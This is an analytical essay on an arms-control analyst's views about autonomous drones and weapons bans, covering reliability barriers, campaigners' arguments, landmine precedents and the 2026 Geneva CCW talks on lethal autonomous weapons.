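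The premise is stronger for weapons that choose their own targets. A drone that crashes in a field wastes a little money, but one that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck kills the people inside. Steckler finds that militaries tolerate less unreliability as autonomy and the stakes increase. Partly for this reason, Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. During the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. But such caution is not guaranteed. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to its budget.

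### Buying weapons that might not work

Parakilas advised planning for the possibility that the technology would fail. Air forces that were counting on expendable drones to add numbers might need cheaper piloted aircraft instead. Navies hoping to hunt submarines with long-range autonomous vessels might have to return to simple, durable ships with crews. Removing the pilot would allow tighter turns, but Parakilas noted that the F-35 fighter was already a bet that stealth, sensors and better weapons mattered more than manoeuvrability. If the technology did fail, campaigners and militaries might even agree not to use it.

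Steckler's findings suggest that the risk varies with size. Large uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters can carry powerful computers and sensors, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy for them is probably close. Small, expendable drones still need major advances in AI models, batteries and computing. The likely result is many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones, which makes swarms less likely. The worry about ships seems justified. Austin Gray, an executive at the uncrewed-ship company Blue Water Autonomy, says such vessels are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins. It is also unclear how a ship with no crew would handle maintenance such as removing a seagull from an engine intake.

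Steckler's eight barriers are technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and the need for human oversight. The January column concentrated on whether the machines would work, but a programme can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative promised thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years, but by its August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades at about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic hurdles, including a selection committee whose officers may have lacked technical expertise.

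Cummings's complaint about culture has also held up. In Iraq in 2006, the US Army found that pairing Apache helicopters with drones raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%, according to a retired colonel who commanded the brigade. The Army later paired Apaches with the ageing Shadow drone, which could not fly in the same wind and rain as the helicopters. Some units left their Shadows at home, yet the programme continued until 2025. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would start "taking away from manned platforms".

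Steckler thinks a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of these barriers, but perhaps too late to mass-produce autonomous drones and reorganise the force around them.

### Parakilas's remarks since joining RAND Europe

Parakilas appears to have published nothing under their own name on drone autonomy since joining RAND Europe. The closest thing is an interview on The International Risk Podcast, *Hypersonic Missiles and Global Strategy*, recorded after November 2025. Other RAND researchers have written about drones. For example, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) calls for changes in US military doctrine, training and culture.

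In the interview, Parakilas described militaries as conservative buyers, for good reason. An officer needs strong evidence before paying four or five times as much for an unproven hypersonic missile instead of buying more weapons that work. Parakilas's examples of proven weapons included one-way attack drones, so at least one kind of cheap, expendable drone had, in this view, become a safe choice.

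Parakilas also explained that attackers launch these slow, basic drones first, then cruise missiles and finally ballistic missiles, so that they all arrive together. Attackers hope the defender will waste expensive interceptors on the drones; the most advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. This further undermines the 2021 premise about failure rates, because a drone that never reaches its target can still use up an interceptor.

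Parakilas also raised speed in 2018, when making an exception for hypersonic weapons. When a weapon is approaching at Mach 5, Parakilas said, "the ethical and legal decision framework is not really relevant", because all that matters is whether an interceptor can destroy it in time. That comment was about shooting down a missile, so it does not show that Parakilas would accept speed as a reason to let a machine choose human targets.

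## Did Parakilas favour a ban or other forms of arms control?

Parakilas came closest to supporting a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, in the conclusions he wrote with Bryce. They thought moving towards a ban "could be a useful strategy", but left it out of their recommendations. In his 2020 and 2021 columns, he wrote about how hard a ban would be to achieve and what might make it easier, but didn't say whether governments should adopt one.

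### The 2018 passage

In their closing chapter of the report by Cummings and colleagues, Bryce and Parakilas raised the subject of a ban while discussing accountability. They mentioned a 2017 open letter in which technologists, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind, urged the UN to protect society from autonomous weapons. They suggested that moving towards a ban could be useful "at this time", though people still disagreed about what it should cover.

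Bryce and Parakilas supported a ban because they worried that the argument over killer robots was crowding out discussion of AI's much broader, non-lethal uses. If governments settled whether a robot could take a life, the public might have room to discuss those other uses. Campaigners generally want a ban for a different reason, which is that they think a machine should never decide to kill a person.

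This only works if governments can agree on a ban quickly. If a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate, killer robots will stay in the headlines all that time. The argument does look better after the Minab school strike, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven, which formally leaves each decision to a person. Software like Maven needed more public attention than it was getting in 2018. But it is hardly a non-lethal use of AI, so Bryce and Parakilas drew too sharp a line between killer robots and everything else.

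They followed the suggestion with an objection they credited to Cummings. Private companies were developing much of the technology behind autonomous weapons, and Bryce and Parakilas described this work as beyond the reach of state regulation. A ban would shrink the market, but it "would likely not prevent the capacity being taken forward". They also worried about who, apart from states, would buy the technology.

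Bryce and Parakilas did not answer the objection. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a ban will prevent the technology, but they suggested a ban for a different reason. A ban could still free up the public debate while companies continued their research, at least until someone turned that research into a weapon.

### The six recommendations

None of the six recommendations at the end of the chapter is a ban. Three have little to do with weapons. Bryce and Parakilas wanted more countries, and a broader range of people within them, to have expertise in AI; governments, companies and foundations to pay for humanitarian uses of AI that would not make a quick profit; and the public to be better educated about what AI can and cannot do.

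Bryce and Parakilas also recommended closer working relationships between public and private AI developers, especially in defence. They thought the defence sector needed to find a way to use commercial innovation, and that openness between institutions would help make critical systems safe and ethical. Closer ties are compatible with a ban, since armies use AI for many things besides choosing targets. But they would also give militaries better access to the commercial research that, on Cummings's argument, makes a ban hard to enforce.

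The recommendation on human–machine interfaces is that developers and regulators should design them carefully and review them constantly. It follows from the worry about centaurs, and would apply to a weapon only if a person were still involved in using it.

The last recommendation, for "clear codes of practice", comes closest to arms control. The codes would spread the benefits of AI while managing its risks. Engineers and policymakers would have to write them together because neither group could do it alone. Bryce and Parakilas did not say whether the codes should be legally binding, who would enforce them or whether they would apply specifically to autonomous weapons.

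They warned that regulating AI may be "fundamentally different from regulating arms or trade flows", though they thought those older models had useful lessons. They did not list the differences, but some are easy to see. Inspectors can count missiles and customs officers can stop a crate of rifles, but software is very easy to copy. It can also have both civilian and military uses. For example, a program that helps a delivery drone avoid pedestrians may also help a military drone find people. An update can also change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. Traditional limits on numbers and transfers would therefore be hard to apply to software, although they could still apply to the drones and missiles that carry it. Rules on testing and use might suit software better.

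### What campaigners say about commercial technology

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had answered the point about commercial research four years earlier, when Scharre made it after the 2014 Chatham House conference. It replied that states regulate industry, so they can regulate private research too. The campaign wanted to prohibit research and development only when the work is explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or could be used for nothing else. Companies could still develop the underlying technology, which has many civilian uses.

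This is a good answer in principle. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, because civilian factories handle chemicals that can also be used in weapons. The treaty bans the weapons but allows civilian industry to operate, subject to inspection. But autonomy is harder to inspect than a chemical plant. The Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is flying it, and a company that makes software that keeps a drone locked on to a target can truthfully say that a pilot is supposed to choose the target first. A rule based on intent would therefore miss companies that sell the parts for a killer robot without advertising one.

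Scharre had argued that the appeal of autonomous weapons might depend largely on whether other countries built them. The Campaign also thought a treaty could stigmatise the weapons so strongly that no major military power would use them. It gave the example of landmines, writing in 2014 that major powers had not used anti-personnel mines in years, although several had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

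That example is much weaker now. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid anti-personnel mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. More than 150 countries remain, so the stigma has not disappeared. But it gave way where governments feared invasion by a neighbour that used mines, roughly as Scharre's argument would predict. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to stigmatise, because armies would be giving up an improving technology rather than a century-old one.

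The Campaign had other reasons to prefer a ban to regulation. One speaker at the conference argued that autonomous weapons cannot be inherently unlawful if their use would be lawful in even one situation. The Campaign replied that people can invent such a situation for any weapon, and that armies do not confine a weapon to a few approved uses once they have it. It also doubted that anyone would answer for mistakes, because commanders could blame a technical failure and engineers who had acted in good faith were unlikely to be liable. Bryce and Parakilas gave much the same reason for keeping a person responsible, but it led them to favour centaurs and codes of practice.

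Blanchard had raised a harder objection, that a ban might cause "more death" if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do. The Campaign disagreed, and also pointed to the argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. Someone who accepts that argument will want a ban even if the machines make fewer mistakes, while people who care only about the number of deaths will want to see the error rates first. Bryce and Parakilas called the question of a robot's authority to kill fundamental, but did not answer it.

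### Parakilas's later doubts

In the October 2020 column on prediction and war, Parakilas called multilateral control of AI an "incredibly heavy lift", referring to militaries' investment in AI generally. Three weeks later, in "Swarms of Glory" for The Diplomat, Parakilas wrote that the movement to ban swarms before they spread faced an "enormously steep climb", and asked whether there was any hope of keeping swarms from armed groups.

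Both remarks are compatible with supporting a ban, since someone can think a treaty would be good and also think governments probably won't agree to it. But the emphasis had changed since 2018, when Bryce and Parakilas presented movement towards a ban as something policymakers could use. A treaty could also do less about armed groups, because insurgents do not sign treaties, though it could still reduce the number of weapons available for them to buy, steal or copy.

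On 2 December 2020 Parakilas published "Can Arms Control Make a 21st-Century Comeback?" According to the one-line summary on The Diplomat's author page, arms control faces difficult prospects because of "an increasingly fractured international system" and the lack of a meaningful hierarchy of threats. The summary, which an editor may have written, does not mention AI or autonomous weapons. It suggests that Parakilas saw a general problem, since governments that distrust each other and disagree about which dangers matter most will struggle to agree on limits for any weapon.

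Parakilas was a little more hopeful in the January 2021 column in The Diplomat about autonomy failing to live up to its promise. Parakilas argued that a weapon that did not work would probably also be unable to obey the laws of war. Campaigners would object to it on principle and militaries would see no use for it, so governments might ban it or avoid it. Parakilas called this a possible "rare moment of convergence" between campaigners and militaries.

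Militaries do find it easier to give up weapons they do not want, and a treaty signed during a period of disappointment might hold when the technology improved. But a weapon can be both useful and unlawful. A drone might be very good at finding armoured vehicles in an empty field but unable to tell a soldier from a farmer. Its army would have good reason to keep it, and the two sides would disagree as much as before. Parakilas also does not say in the column what he would want if the technology succeeded.

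The latest relevant publication is *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, which Parakilas and ten RAND Europe colleagues wrote for the British Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office in 2024. It examines the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI for the UK. Because it has eleven authors and a government client, it is poor evidence of Parakilas's own view on a ban.

### Where the treaty talks stood in December 2026

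Governments had made some progress by the autumn of 2026. In 2023 the members of the CCW had told a group of experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported using it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

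On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. There was also broad support at the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution. The campaign Stop Killer Robots headlined its report on that autumn's vote *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

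Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

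About 100 of the 128 member countries wanted legally binding rules. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The US then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings.

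The delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November, agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because countries can draft an instrument for two years and end up with voluntary guidelines.

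By December 2026, countries had agreed on a definition and a deadline, but they had no treaty and no commitment to negotiate a binding one. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that countries should be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework. Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty used an outside process in the 1990s and had a treaty within about a year. But the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons could stay away, and the treaty would then depend on stigma, which has weakened for landmines.

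These events support Parakilas's view that control would be difficult, and the consensus rule makes a fractured international system a greater obstacle. They fit less well with the reason given in "Swarms of Glory", that swarms would appeal to rich and poor countries alike. The strongest resistance in Geneva came from major arms producers, while Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the countries pressing for rules. However, a country that supports a treaty may still be interested in the weapons, and some governments may want rules because they expect richer rivals to acquire them first.

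The talks also show that a ban and regulation can be combined, since a binding treaty could prohibit some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using others. The Red Cross describes what it wants as an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The codes of practice that Bryce and Parakilas recommended could be part of such a treaty or replace it. They might look similar to the optional guidelines the US proposed, but Parakilas has not supported the US position in his writing.

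### How much comes from the earlier weapons work?

Parakilas had worked for the Arms Control Association and Action on Armed Violence, and had studied the arms trade in Mexico. The author note in the report by Cummings and colleagues lists these jobs and research subjects, but neither the chapter nor the columns on swarms and failed technology connect them to his views on autonomous weapons. Any influence of the jobs on the 2018 passage on a ban is therefore a guess, although Action on Armed Violence did send people to the 2014 conference as part of the Campaign.

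Two points plausibly overlap in subject with Parakilas's earlier research. The recommendation to learn from the regulation of arms and trade flows would come naturally to someone who had studied gun trafficking, but it could just as easily have come from Bryce, who co-wrote it and had worked on explosive weapons. The worry about armed groups getting hold of swarms is Parakilas's own and is close to the subject of the earlier research on cartels and militant groups, but it is also common among people who have never studied either. In November 2026 Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors could easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

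Parakilas wrote the sceptical columns as a consultant in Lagos, before joining the US Embassy in London or RAND Europe, and the objection about commercial technology was already in the 2018 chapter. The dates do not support the idea that Parakilas grew more doubtful about a ban after moving closer to governments and their armed forces.
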